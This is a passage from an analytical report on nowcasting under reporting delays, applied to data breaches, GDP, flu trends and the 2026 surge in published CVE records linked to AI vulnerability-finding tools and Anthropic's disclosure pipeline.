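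Of the methods in this section, back-calculation comes closest to inferring a hidden cause from its late effects. Estimating how many flaws AI tools found this spring, using only the advisories published since, poses much the same problems that epidemiologists faced when they used the method. The published record may not give the date of discovery, the delay between discovery and publication may have to be estimated from a small and unusual sample, and the newest months are the hardest to estimate.

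### Late reports of data breaches

Data breaches take a long time to surface. A major breach at the hotel company Marriott began in 2014 and became public in 2018. Databases of cyber incidents therefore nearly always show a fall in the latest years.

Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, merged several incident databases for a firm that models cyber risk for insurers. They estimated the delay distribution separately for overlapping two-year windows, then divided each month's reported count by the share of that month's incidents they expected to have been reported so far. The distribution had two peaks, with between 8% and 18% of incidents surfacing quickly and the rest much later. The average delay in the quick group rose from less than 60 days until early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018.

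The raw counts fell after 2016, while the corrected counts rose. To check the method, the researchers used it to predict how the counts would look a year later. Using the data as it stood in December 2017, they predicted too few incidents for the more recent months. Using the data as it stood in December 2018, they generally predicted too many, except for the most recent months. Reporting delays probably kept changing after each estimate. The check supports treating the raw decline as an artefact of late reporting, but gives less reason to trust the exact size of the corrected rise.

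*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) fits a Bayesian model to data breaches from 2018 to 2022, using public reports collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit. IBNR stands for "incurred but not reported". The paper uses reports that arrived during 2023 to score the model's estimates of how many breaches were still unreported. The root mean squared error, an average that gives large errors more weight, was 3.0 incidents for this model and 26.1 for the basic chain ladder. Three more elaborate standard methods had errors between 7.2 and 16.6.

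The paper gives its totals as insurance costs, at $4.35 million per breach, so dividing by that figure gives the number of breaches. By the end of 2022, 1,309 of that year's breaches had been reported. The model predicted 413 more, and 372 arrived, so its estimate of the missing part was 11% too high. These counts don't fit the paper's description of its data, which gives 859 incidents for all six years, when the final count for 2022 alone is 1,681. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also excludes every breach that took more than a year to be reported, which makes the problem easier than the one an insurer faces.

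December 2022 shows why the chain ladder did so badly. Of the 272 breaches eventually counted for that month, 155 were reported within it, compared with 5 of January's 91. Multiplying December's 155 by January's ratio would give about 2,800 breaches, because the method treats faster reporting as a sign of more breaches. The Bayesian model came close, at about 265. It predicts each missing cell from a smooth trend over months and delays, with no separate term for any one month. An unusual month therefore can't distort its estimate, but a real surge in December would also have barely changed its estimate of how many reports were still to come.

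*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses more uniform data. Many American states require companies to notify the state attorney general of a breach, and eight of the states that publish these filings give the dates of both the breach and the notice. The researchers left out breaches from before notification became compulsory, so that a new law would not look like a rise in attacks. The data cover 2012 to 2021, with a shorter period for most states.

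California took two quarters to receive 65% of the filings for breaches at the start of 2012 that affected more than 500 residents, and three quarters for such breaches at the end of 2021. In Indiana, the time to receive 80% of the filings for breaches that affected fewer than 250 residents rose from two quarters to four between 2017 and 2021. Across the states, the share of breaches reported in the quarter in which they happened fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. Scaling up the newest quarter's reports in 2021 using the 2017 share would therefore have given at most about half of the true number of breaches.

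The average delay can hide such a change. In Montana it shortened slightly after 2017, but the share reported in the first quarter fell from 35% to 12%. A nowcast of the newest quarter depends on that share. Reports can also bunch up. Indiana received 24% fewer filings than modelled in the last quarter of 2017 and 31% more than modelled in the next quarter.

When Avanzi and colleagues added an estimate of the breaches that had happened but not yet been reported, an apparent decline after 2020 became a rise in every state. They concluded that nobody should use the basic chain ladder on these data. They could not tell whether companies were taking longer to discover breaches or longer to report them, because most states don't publish the discovery date. Their correction assumes that companies reported a constant share of breaches.

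### Economic nowcasting

Economists also nowcast gross domestic product (GDP). The first official US estimate comes out about a month after each quarter ends, and no partial count appears beforehand, so there is no triangle to complete. Economists instead use monthly figures for jobs, retail sales, factory output and trade, which come out on different days and usually before GDP.

A common tool, the dynamic factor model, assumes that a few hidden factors, such as the general state of business, drive all the series. It estimates from past data how strongly each series moves with the factors. To combine monthly and quarterly data, it treats quarterly GDP as a monthly series that is visible only every third month. It fills any gaps with its own predictions.

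A new figure changes the nowcast only if it differs from what the model predicted. Suppose the model predicted 150,000 new jobs, the official figure is 50,000, and past data imply that GDP growth is 0.002 percentage points lower for every 1,000 jobs below the prediction. The nowcast of GDP growth then falls by 0.2 percentage points. If the official figure had been 150,000, the nowcast would not have changed.

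These models work fairly well in ordinary times. GDPNow, a related model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, has missed the first official estimate of GDP growth by about 0.8 percentage points on average with its last nowcast of the quarter. That is useful, but the error is large when annual growth is usually between 2% and 3%. Early in a quarter, when few monthly figures exist, nowcasts do little better than a long-run average.

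GDP nowcasts do worse when the relationship between the monthly series and GDP changes. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the pandemic had made the data too volatile for the model, and brought back a redesigned version two years later. In early 2025, traders rushed gold into the United States ahead of possible tariffs, which raised the monthly import figures. Higher imports normally go with lower GDP, but official GDP leaves out most gold of this kind. GDPNow's final estimate for the quarter was −2.7%, or −1.5% in a version adjusted for gold, while the first official estimate was −0.3%.

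### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failed nowcast. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes one to two weeks to publish the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness. In 2008 Google began estimating the same figure from the previous day's searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with past CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best.

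The service missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, probably because people search differently in a new pandemic than in an ordinary winter. Google then rebuilt the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate was about double the CDC's figure. In a 2014 article in *Science*, David Lazer and three co-authors found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

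They gave two main reasons. First, choosing 45 terms from 50 million to fit only 1,152 data points is bound to pick up coincidences, and many terms about high-school basketball had matched the flu because both peak in winter. Second, Google had kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches. This changed what people typed without changing how many were ill, and the model could not distinguish these changes from changes in illness.

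Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simpler projection from the CDC's own two-week-old figures. Combining those figures with the search data reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained information, but they worked better as a supplement to the late record than as a replacement. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### When the delay pattern itself is changing

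All these methods estimate a pattern from past data and assume it still holds. The chain ladder does this with the delay pattern, and economic nowcasts and Google's do it with the link between an early series and a late one. Models like those of Lison and Hawryluk allow the delay pattern to change over time, but they estimate the change from reports that have already arrived, so they mostly miss a change that began last month.

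AI can change the number of events and the speed of reporting at the same time. AI tools may find more flaws, which lengthens the reviewers' queue, but may also help reviewers get through it. The three versions of March from the first example show the difficulty. The last column assumes that 75%, 65% and 90% of March's events, respectively, will have been reported by the end of April.

| What happened in March | True events | Reported by end of March | Chain-ladder estimate | Reported by end of April |
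|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review speed unchanged | 280 | 140 | 280 | 210 |
| More events, slower review | 400 | 140 | 280 | 260 |
| Events at January's level, faster review | 200 | 140 | 280 | 180 |

The three cases look different by the end of April, so comparing the second month's reports with the number predicted a month earlier is a simple test of whether the delay pattern has changed. The chain ladder adapts slowly. Suppose review stays slow and 175 of April's 500 events have been reported by the end of the month. The method now averages March's slower pattern with the two older ones, which gives a first factor of about 1.64 and an estimate of about 380 events, still 24% too low.

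A strict queue is worse. In the earlier example of reviewers who can handle 1,500 reports a month, no report from the latest two and a half months has come out by month 12. A triangle by date of arrival would have empty cells for those months, and the chain ladder would multiply zero by its factors and estimate zero arrivals, just when arrivals are at their highest. Most people would notice a zero, but a queue that lets a few urgent reports through would produce small numbers instead, which are easier to believe.

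The evidence suggests that the assumption of stable reporting delays doesn't hold for software flaws in 2026. That spring, the wait for GitHub's review went from typically under a day to several weeks for a meaningful share of advisories. Forecasts of the year's CVE total, based on the pattern of earlier years, were also far too low. The breach filings show that a delay pattern can change a lot within four years even without a change of that size. The assumption is safer for records with a fixed calendar, such as the monthly payroll survey, because a surge in layoffs doesn't make an employer's form much longer.

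The mpox nowcasts show how to handle changes with known dates. The NVD announced when it would stop enriching most older records, so a forecaster can drop the months before 15 April 2026 from the triangle, or edit them to match the new rules. When nobody has announced a change, a forecaster can only put a range on the share reported so far. In the example, if a forecaster thinks that between 35% and 70% of March's events had been reported by the end of the month, the estimate for March runs from 200 to 400. That range includes both no growth since January and a doubling.

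## Published security advisories and the surge of 2026

CNAs published about 48,000 CVE records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and about 106,000 in the first eleven months of 2026. The rise became steep after April, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model that could find software flaws without human guidance. Analysts disagreed about what caused the early part of the rise. A forecast made in May, using four months of data, was too low by almost half.

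### The year month by month

The table shows Epoch AI's counts of CVE records by publication date, as of 5 December 2026. The last column shows projections that Gamblin (2026) made on 5 May in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, using data up to the end of April.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Gamblin's projection for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | |
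| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 5,326 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 5,498 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 5,761 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 5,499 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 5,736 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 5,784 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5,593 |
| December | 5,432 | | 6,143 |

From January to November 2025, monthly counts stayed between 3,000 and 4,350, and a few publishers could raise or lower them. The November count was about a quarter lower than a year earlier. In *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, Gooding attributes the drop to slowdowns at a few large CNAs. One of them, Patchstack, which covers add-ons for the website software WordPress, had slowed during an internal migration.

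January 2026 was almost identical to the January before. February was 20% higher than a year earlier and March 48% higher.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. The company gave access only to a small group of large technology companies, hoping that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools (Fortune, 2026). The partners in this effort, called Project Glasswing, include Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, and they received the model in late March, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By 22 May Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, not all of them public. OpenAI started a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May.

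The published count fell from March to April, partly because March included some large batches. On 25 March alone, CNAs published 619 records, including 248 from Patchstack, 116 from Linux and 87 from Apple. From May to October the count rose by 14% to 26% each month.

Before June, Microsoft published about 100 advisories on its monthly patch day. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Dontje (2026) in *There's only so much code*, an article by Cisco's security research group Talos. Dontje attributes most of the newly found flaws to AI models searching old code, some of it decades old, in widely used products.

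Growth nearly stopped in November, when the total was 1% higher than in October, or 5% higher per day because November is shorter. Dontje expects the numbers to level off and then fall once vendors have cleaned up their old code and started using AI to check new code as they write it. November's figure fits that, but it also fits a queue that has reached its capacity. GitHub had capped private reports in October, and OpenJS had just paused its own. The published series can't show which explanation is right, and one month is too little to establish a plateau.

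### The same year in different counts

News outlets reported that the year's CVE total had passed 100,000 in mid-November, but the exact day depends on the source. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November and the statistics site CVE.ICU's as 97,664 the next morning. Epoch AI had 100,928 on 21 November, so its count passed 100,000 about a week after VulnCheck's. A forecast of 100,000 by 15 November would have been correct by VulnCheck's count but not by the other two.

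Totals for 2025 are closer together. CVE.ICU has 48,150 and Epoch 47,801, and The Stack reported 48,185 from Gamblin's analysis.

Google's and Epoch's counts differ more in growth rate than in monthly totals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has a monthly series, which Greig (2026), in *Google*, summarised for the news site The Record. It rises 113%, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, passing 10,000 in July. Epoch's series rises 187% over the same period, from 4,275 to 12,252. Google's figure is higher than Epoch's in January but lower in August, so the difference can't come only from one compiler including more kinds of record than the other.

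Part of the August gap may come from when each compiler collected the data. The monthly counts in *CVE trends* (2026), from the security company SOCRadar, are all slightly above Epoch's for January to July. Its August count, as of about 3 September, was 10,536, 14% below Epoch's later one. SOCRadar's copy of the CVE list was probably missing some of the latest records, so even a count by publication date can start out too low.

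NIST reported that submissions to the NVD in the first quarter of 2026 were about a third higher than a year earlier. Epoch's publication counts for the same two quarters show a 23% increase. As far as outsiders can tell, neither figure is wrong, but a question that specifies only "CVEs published in 2026" leaves it unclear whether several thousand records should count.

The meaning of "serious" is even less settled. Epoch uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and counts 7.0 and above as high and 9.0 and above as critical. By that standard, 57% of August's records were high or critical. Google's analysts call a flaw high-risk only if an attacker could exploit it reliably and do notable direct damage without getting past a major obstacle. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*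 that 350 of August's flaws, or 3%, met Google's standard. That was still 167% more than the 131 in January. Google attributes the rise to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors disclosing many flaws at once, and its researchers named Oracle and the router-software company Totolink among the main sources.

The total also includes flaws in software that few people run. SOCRadar's vendor ranking lists 502 CVEs for Code Projects, a site that offers sample programs to students, and 247 for Cisco, whose equipment carries much of the world's internet traffic. For this reason, Epoch's analysis of serious flaws leaves out most CNAs and tracks 21 large vendors and open-source projects.

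### FIRST's forecasts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association of people who respond to cyberattacks, publishes a yearly forecast of the number of CVEs. In February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, or about half to double the median.

The range looked very cautious at the time, because FIRST reported that its forecast for the year before had been off by only 7.48%, and the lower end would have required a 38% fall from 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026), FIRST also said a total between 70,000 and 100,000 was possible.

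Gamblin, who works at Cisco and belongs to FIRST's forecasting team, checked the forecast in May. He counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April and compared them with a monthly forecast totaling 13,873 for the same period. The count was 6,420, or 46.3%, above the forecast, and most of the coverage used that percentage.

But the monthly forecast doesn't match the published median of 59,427. Its twelve months add up to 43,757, 9% below the 2025 total. Gamblin calls it FIRST's February forecast and doesn't explain the gap. The actual count for the first four months was only 2% higher than a third of the published median, which is 19,809.

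Part of the 46.3% therefore came from a low baseline. CNAs published about 15,940 records in the first four months of 2025, and the baseline for the same months of 2026 was about 2,070 lower. That difference accounts for roughly a third of the "overshoot" of 6,420, and it would have appeared even if CNAs had published no more records than in 2025.

Gamblin then projected 65,632 for the whole year, 50% above 43,757 but only 10% above the median that FIRST had announced. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June, and journalists reported the numbers together. For example, Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, put the 46.3% in the same passage as the median of 59,427. The 46.3% can't be relative to that median, because a year running 46.3% above it would have been heading for about 87,000 CVEs, not 66,000.

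The mix-up made the February forecast look worse than it was and the update look like a bigger correction than it was. The new figure accounted for almost none of the surge, but someone who believed FIRST had just raised its forecast by half might reasonably have thought it accounted for all of it.

The projection for the remaining months was nearly flat, between 5,326 and 6,143 a month, and for May it was lower than the actual count for either March or April. This is because Gamblin used exponential smoothing, which in its basic form keeps a running average that gives recent days more weight than older ones, then extends that average forward with the usual seasonal ups and downs. More elaborate versions also carry a trend forward, but the daily data since January 2020 mostly show slow, noisy growth, and two high months aren't enough to make a model fitted to them project a much steeper trend.

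Gamblin wrote that the model treats the current publication pattern as permanent. He warned that the numbers could come in well below the projection if GitHub ran out of old advisories to catalogue. He also expected AI-assisted code auditing to become important in the second half of the year, but the model did not account for it.

From May to November, CNAs published about 85,800 records, compared with a projected 39,200. November's count was three times its projection. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000 records, and the projected total of 65,632 will have been 47% too low.

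Extending the growth rate from April to June to the end of the year would have predicted about 121,000, which is very close, but mostly by luck. The same method gives 146,000 at the end of March and, because December 2025 was unusually high, 160,000 before the year started. In May, a range would have helped readers plan staff for the autumn, but Gamblin gave a single figure for each month, along with reasons to doubt those figures.

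There was also no obvious number to add to the forecast for AI. If someone in late May had accepted Anthropic's claim of 10,000 serious flaws and assumed that all of them would receive CVE records by December, the forecast would have risen to about 76,000. Most of the later records must have come from people outside Project Glasswing or from later work by its partners, and nobody had a count of either in May.

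Later forecasts were also too low. In late September, CISA had counted more than 67,000 CVEs for the year and cited a projection of 96,000 by the end of December, according to Greig. Epoch's count passed 96,000 around the middle of November.

February's wide interval has held up better than any of the later single figures, but it will probably turn out to be wrong too. By 5 December, Epoch had counted about 109,350 records for the year. Passing the interval's upper limit of 117,673 would take about 320 more a day, and November averaged 574. A 90% interval should miss one year in ten, so a miss alone wouldn't make the forecast a bad one.

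### Cataloguing or discovery

In May Gamblin attributed the growth to two organisations that had begun to catalogue far more flaws than before, and wrote that "this is not a vulnerability explosion". GitHub published 785 CVE records in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. According to Gamblin, it had expanded its curation team and was assigning CVE identifiers to flaws previously listed only in its own database. VulnCheck, a CNA of last resort that numbers flaws no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 records to 837.

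The arithmetic supports him, since the two increases add up to 4,339 and the total for January to April was about 4,350 higher than in 2025. Changes at all the other CNAs nearly cancelled out. For example, Patchstack's count fell by 1,391 and MITRE's by 530, while the count for VulDB, a database that accepts reports from the public, rose by 791.

On this reading, the rise came from a change in coverage, because new records for old flaws count toward the month of publication. Gamblin noted this limitation and concluded that the number of newly discovered flaws was growing more slowly than the published counts. The CVE Program has also increased the number of organisations that may assign identifiers, which has a similar effect. The tracking site Zero Day Clock cites this as one reason records have grown.

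The argument has two weaknesses. Gamblin didn't say how many of GitHub's 4,313 records were for old flaws, though he could have estimated it by comparing the date of each fix with the date of its record, and GitHub was also receiving far more private reports of new flaws by the spring. Some of the growth at GitHub may also have replaced work at MITRE, as when Ruby switched from MITRE to GitHub, although that would not raise the total.

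Nine days after Gamblin's analysis, Garrity (2026) examined the same months in *The First CVE Wave* and saw signs of AI. Garrity works for VulnCheck, one of the two organisations whose cataloguing Gamblin had pointed to. He found that records were up 563% on the year before for Google's Chrome browser, 170% for the Apache open-source projects and 157% for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. These increases are harder to attribute to cataloguing, since browser makers have numbered their own flaws for years. Gamblin's data contain the same pattern. He wrote that Anthropic's models had found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and that a newer model had found 271 old bugs fixed in Firefox 150.

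In Gamblin's count, Chrome gained 200 records and Mozilla 103. These were large percentage increases, but together they made up only about 7% of the net growth. In early May both men were right about what they had measured. Cataloguing explained most of the volume, and the browser makers' increases showed where the next rise would come from.

Neither could have captured much of Mythos's own contribution. Researchers traditionally give vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and partners had received the model only in late March. A flaw found in the first week and kept secret for the full period would have come out in late June. Data that ended on 30 April would therefore have missed nearly all such flaws, a problem known as right truncation. Gamblin's observation that AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of the total was correct for published records but a poor guide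 to what vendors were fixing in private.

Epoch AI's later analysis, *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2 July 2026), used a narrower set of reporters. It counted high and critical flaws published by the 21 large organisations and found far more in June than in any earlier month. An August update put the count at about 1,550 for June and about 2,500 for July. The July count was five times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement.

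Choosing these 21 organisations removes both of Gamblin's main causes. VulnCheck isn't among them, and GitHub is included only for flaws in its own products. They are companies and projects that mostly assign numbers to flaws in their own software, and there is no sign that they all began to catalogue old flaws in the same month. Across all CNAs, July had about 5,420 serious flaws, roughly 3,800 above the monthly average for 2025. The 21 accounted for at least 2,000 of that increase, more than half.

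This rules out cataloguing as the main cause of the summer's rise. As Epoch AI acknowledges, it doesn't show how much of the rise came from better tools and how much from people looking harder. An announcement that a model can break into major operating systems would make vendors check their products even if they never used the model. The distinction matters for forecasting because people's attention can move elsewhere within months, while the tools stay and get cheaper.

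The timing also counts against attributing the whole surge to Mythos. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, the independent analyst Poleg tracks twenty vendors, nearly the same group as Epoch's, and finds that the number of serious flaws was already rising in February and March. Mythos was announced on 7 April, and partners had access only from the end of March, so their early use might explain a little of March's rise but none of February's. Poleg marks the announcement on the chart but says the mark isn't evidence of a cause.

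AI may still have contributed to February's rise, since earlier models could also find flaws, as the Firefox 148 example shows. But a forecaster who took 7 April as the start of the surge would date it too late and credit one product with work that several had contributed to.

By autumn most analysts attributed the larger share of the surge to AI. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register, as Cornelißen quotes him, that AI-driven searching accounted for "a majority of what we're seeing". VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 CVEs up to 9 November, about half a percent of the year's total, but that figure leaves out flaws that others found with AI tools. CVE records don't require finders to say whether they used AI, so Bressers' majority is an expert's estimate, not a count.

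By June, FIRST's explanation for the rise had shifted towards AI within about six weeks. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary by the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, says that the June update by Gamblin and his colleague Eireann Leverett attributed the rise to AI-assisted discovery as well as changes in reporting. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) went further and named AI tools as the main cause. This shift would normally imply faster growth, but the forecast for the year stayed at 66,000.

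The evidence fits a surge in two parts. Up to April, most of the extra records came from cataloguing, though there was also some early growth at large vendors. From about June, most came from new discoveries in existing software. Gamblin's explanation was sound for the months he had data on, but he wrongly expected the same pattern to continue.

### How the published figures changed afterwards

Epoch's two analyses of serious flaws, about a month apart, gave different accounts of the same June.

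| | Version of 2 July | Version of August |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws in June 2026 | about 1,500 | about 1,550 |
| Highest month before Mythos | about 440 | about 490 |
| June compared with that month | more than 3.5 times | more than 3 times |

The multiple fell because the old record rose by 11%. June's figure rose only slightly, if at all, since 3.5 times 440 is already 1,540 and the first version may have rounded that down. Epoch explains that severity ratings and records change after publication, as people score and correct them, and that this had increased its figures for 2025.

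With this kind of revision, the newest month's count is too high if later revisions lower it and too low if they raise it. In July nobody could have known which would happen. A forecaster who asked "Will July exceed three times the pre-Mythos record?" would have needed to say which version of the record counted.

Revisions to the total number of CVEs are tiny by comparison. On 5 May, Gamblin counted 20,293 records for January to April. On 5 December, Epoch counted 20,264 for the same months from the same public repository, 29 (about 0.1%) fewer. Epoch's total for January to October fell by seven between 21 November and 5 December, from 88,841 to 88,834. Over the same two weeks, its count for October fell from 17,004 to 17,001 and its count for April from 5,650 to 5,649. CNAs probably rejected some of the missing records after publication.

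A count of all CVEs by publication date is therefore close to final once the month ends, while a count by severity is not, because severity depends on someone assigning a score. Epoch puts records without a score in a separate "unknown" class, which made up 3.5% of the total in June and 8.7% in November.

The increase seems to have come from records added between Epoch's two late versions. On 21 November, 572 of the month's 12,087 records (4.7%) had no score. By 5 December, the month's total had grown by 5,136 and its unscored total by 921, which suggests that about 18% of the late arrivals were unscored. The figure for the first days of December was 19%. The records' age alone doesn't explain this, because those in the earlier version were just as new when Epoch counted them. Either some CNAs had begun to publish large batches without scores, or the outside organisations that fill in missing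 scores had fallen behind.

The count of serious flaws fell from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November, the first monthly fall since April. If the unscored records in both months had the same mix of severities as the scored ones, the figures would be about 8,840 and 8,750, a fall of 1% instead of 6%. The mix may well be different, and October's unscored records hardly changed in the two weeks between versions, so some of them may never get a score. The apparent fall is too small to rely on until the scores stop changing.

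### Ratings from the National Vulnerability Database

For most of the programme's history, anyone who wanted to know how severe CVEs were looked at the NVD, whose analysts scored nearly all of them. The backlog that started in early 2024 weakened that practice, and the policy of April 2026 ended it. NIST repeatedly promised in 2024 and 2025 to clear the backlog, according to The Record, but in April 2026 Harold Booth of NIST said more than 30,000 records were waiting.

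The new priorities leave out a lot of software. The categories NIST treats as critical include operating systems, web browsers, password and identity systems, and backup tools, according to Help Net Security. Users can ask by email for a review of a record outside the priorities, but NIST hasn't said how fast it will respond.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score and now relies on the CNA's. For flaws in commercial products, the CNA is often the vendor, so the main public rating is increasingly the vendor's judgement of its own product.

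A time series of NVD ratings is likely to show a break in April 2026 and to be distorted before then. The NVD has scored a roughly constant number of records each month, however many it received, so Poleg avoids its ratings. A chart of its "critical" ratings would understate a rise in critical flaws, most of all when the rise was fastest.

This may explain a contradiction in the mid-year reports. Trend Micro (2026), citing Gamblin's analysis of NVD and CVE Program data, reported that the share of critical flaws had roughly halved as the total grew. Epoch's figures, which take the CNA's own score first, show the share rising from 8.4% of records in the first half of 2025 to 10.4% in the first half of 2026. The two analysts' counts for 2025 had nearly matched, with 3,984 critical CVEs in Gamblin's and 3,986 in Epoch's. If Gamblin's figures for 2026 relied on NVD scores, the share would have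 fallen because many critical flaws had not yet been rated by an analyst. The reported halving was probably an artefact of NVD's backlog.

The gap between the number of records published and the NVD's capacity to review them has grown since then. In 2025 NVD analysts enriched about 3,500 records a month, while CNAs published about 4,000. At that pace, the analysts would have enriched about one in five of the records published in October 2026. Because the NVD now selects which records to enrich, comparing the enriched records of 2024 and 2026 would make flaws appear to have become more dangerous and more concentrated in major products even if they hadn't.

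## Flaws found, fixed and exploited

A CVE record appears after someone has found a flaw, and attackers may exploit the flaw later. Few organisations publish counts of flaws at the stages before a CVE record, but Anthropic does for the open-source part of Project Glasswing.

### From candidate to fix

Anthropic's Claude models scan a project's code for suspected flaws, called candidates until someone checks them. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some of these, judge whether they are real and how serious they are, and write reports for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on its dashboard on 2 November.

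| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| All reports | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
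| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

About 28,400 candidates, three quarters of the total, had neither reached a reviewer nor gone straight to a maintainer. This supports Anthropic's description of human review as the "rate limiting step". The queue is also getting longer. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its 23,019 candidates at the pace so far. Between 22 May and 2 November, the company added about 15,000 candidates and about 3,500 reports. At that pace, reporting the unreported candidates would take more than four years, even if Claude found no more.

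The firms also don't report every flaw they confirm. Some will never go to a maintainer, because the firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws it lacks the capacity to report.

The 12% patch rate is low partly because many of the reports were recent. More than half of those listed in November were not yet in Anthropic's records in early September, so many maintainers had probably not had the 90 days Anthropic normally allows before publishing details. Following one batch of reports would be a fairer test. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, according to dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). If all 629 patches had been for that batch, maintainers would have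 fixed 39% of it in a little over five months. The true share must be lower because some patches were for later reports.

From September to November, reports grew by about 2,800 and patches by about 200. The bottleneck was therefore moving from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Anthropic moved it further on 8 October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends enrolled projects its findings immediately, without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that reviewers had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and the service suits those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

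### Two counts of the same fixes

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. It does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not altered them.

| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
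| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) relies on the ledger. In eight weeks, candidates rose by 45% and ledger entries by 169%, while the number of fixes rose by 15. In September, 10.5% of candidates were in the ledger, and 7.4% of ledger entries were marked as fixed. In November, the figures were 19.4% and 3.0%. Fixes fell from 0.8% to 0.6% of all candidates, which Garrity called "a staggering failure".

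The dashboard shows 208 new patches for the same eight weeks. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), wondered whether Anthropic was using AI to maintain the ledger and checking it too little. It is at least as likely that the ledger records the same fixes later than the dashboard does. The two sources almost agree on the number of reports. The ledger lists 4,866 findings as disclosed and 217 as fixed, 5,083 in total, and the dashboard has 5,087. The 412 missing fixes are therefore probably in the ledger under "disclosed". Anthropic reveals which project an entry concerns only when the disclosure window closes, and it may not mark the entry as fixed until then.

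VulnCheck describes the ledger's 7,349 entries as "made public", but most consist only of a hash, some dates, a status and severity ratings. Anthropic also updates the ledger in bulk. It stayed at 1,611 entries from May until about the start of September, while more than 150 findings passed their disclosure deadlines. Garrity was right to criticise this. Because of the bulk updates, neither the flat count in summer nor the steep rise in autumn reflects the pace of the work.

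### What the low numbers show about capability

VulnCheck argues more broadly that the results don't match Anthropic's launch claim of thousands of serious flaws. By 9 November Garrity had credited the company with only 442 CVEs, two of which attackers had used. Some of his other evidence is strong. Eighteen of the flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is a drawback of leaving findings in a queue. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%.

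The severity gap depends on who rates the flaws, though. The outside firms gave the same severity rating as Claude on 88% of 1,868 findings. Anthropic explains that maintainers apply rules specific to their projects, and the maintainers know best how people use their software. A forecaster estimating how many serious flaws Claude has found should probably discount Claude's own ratings heavily.

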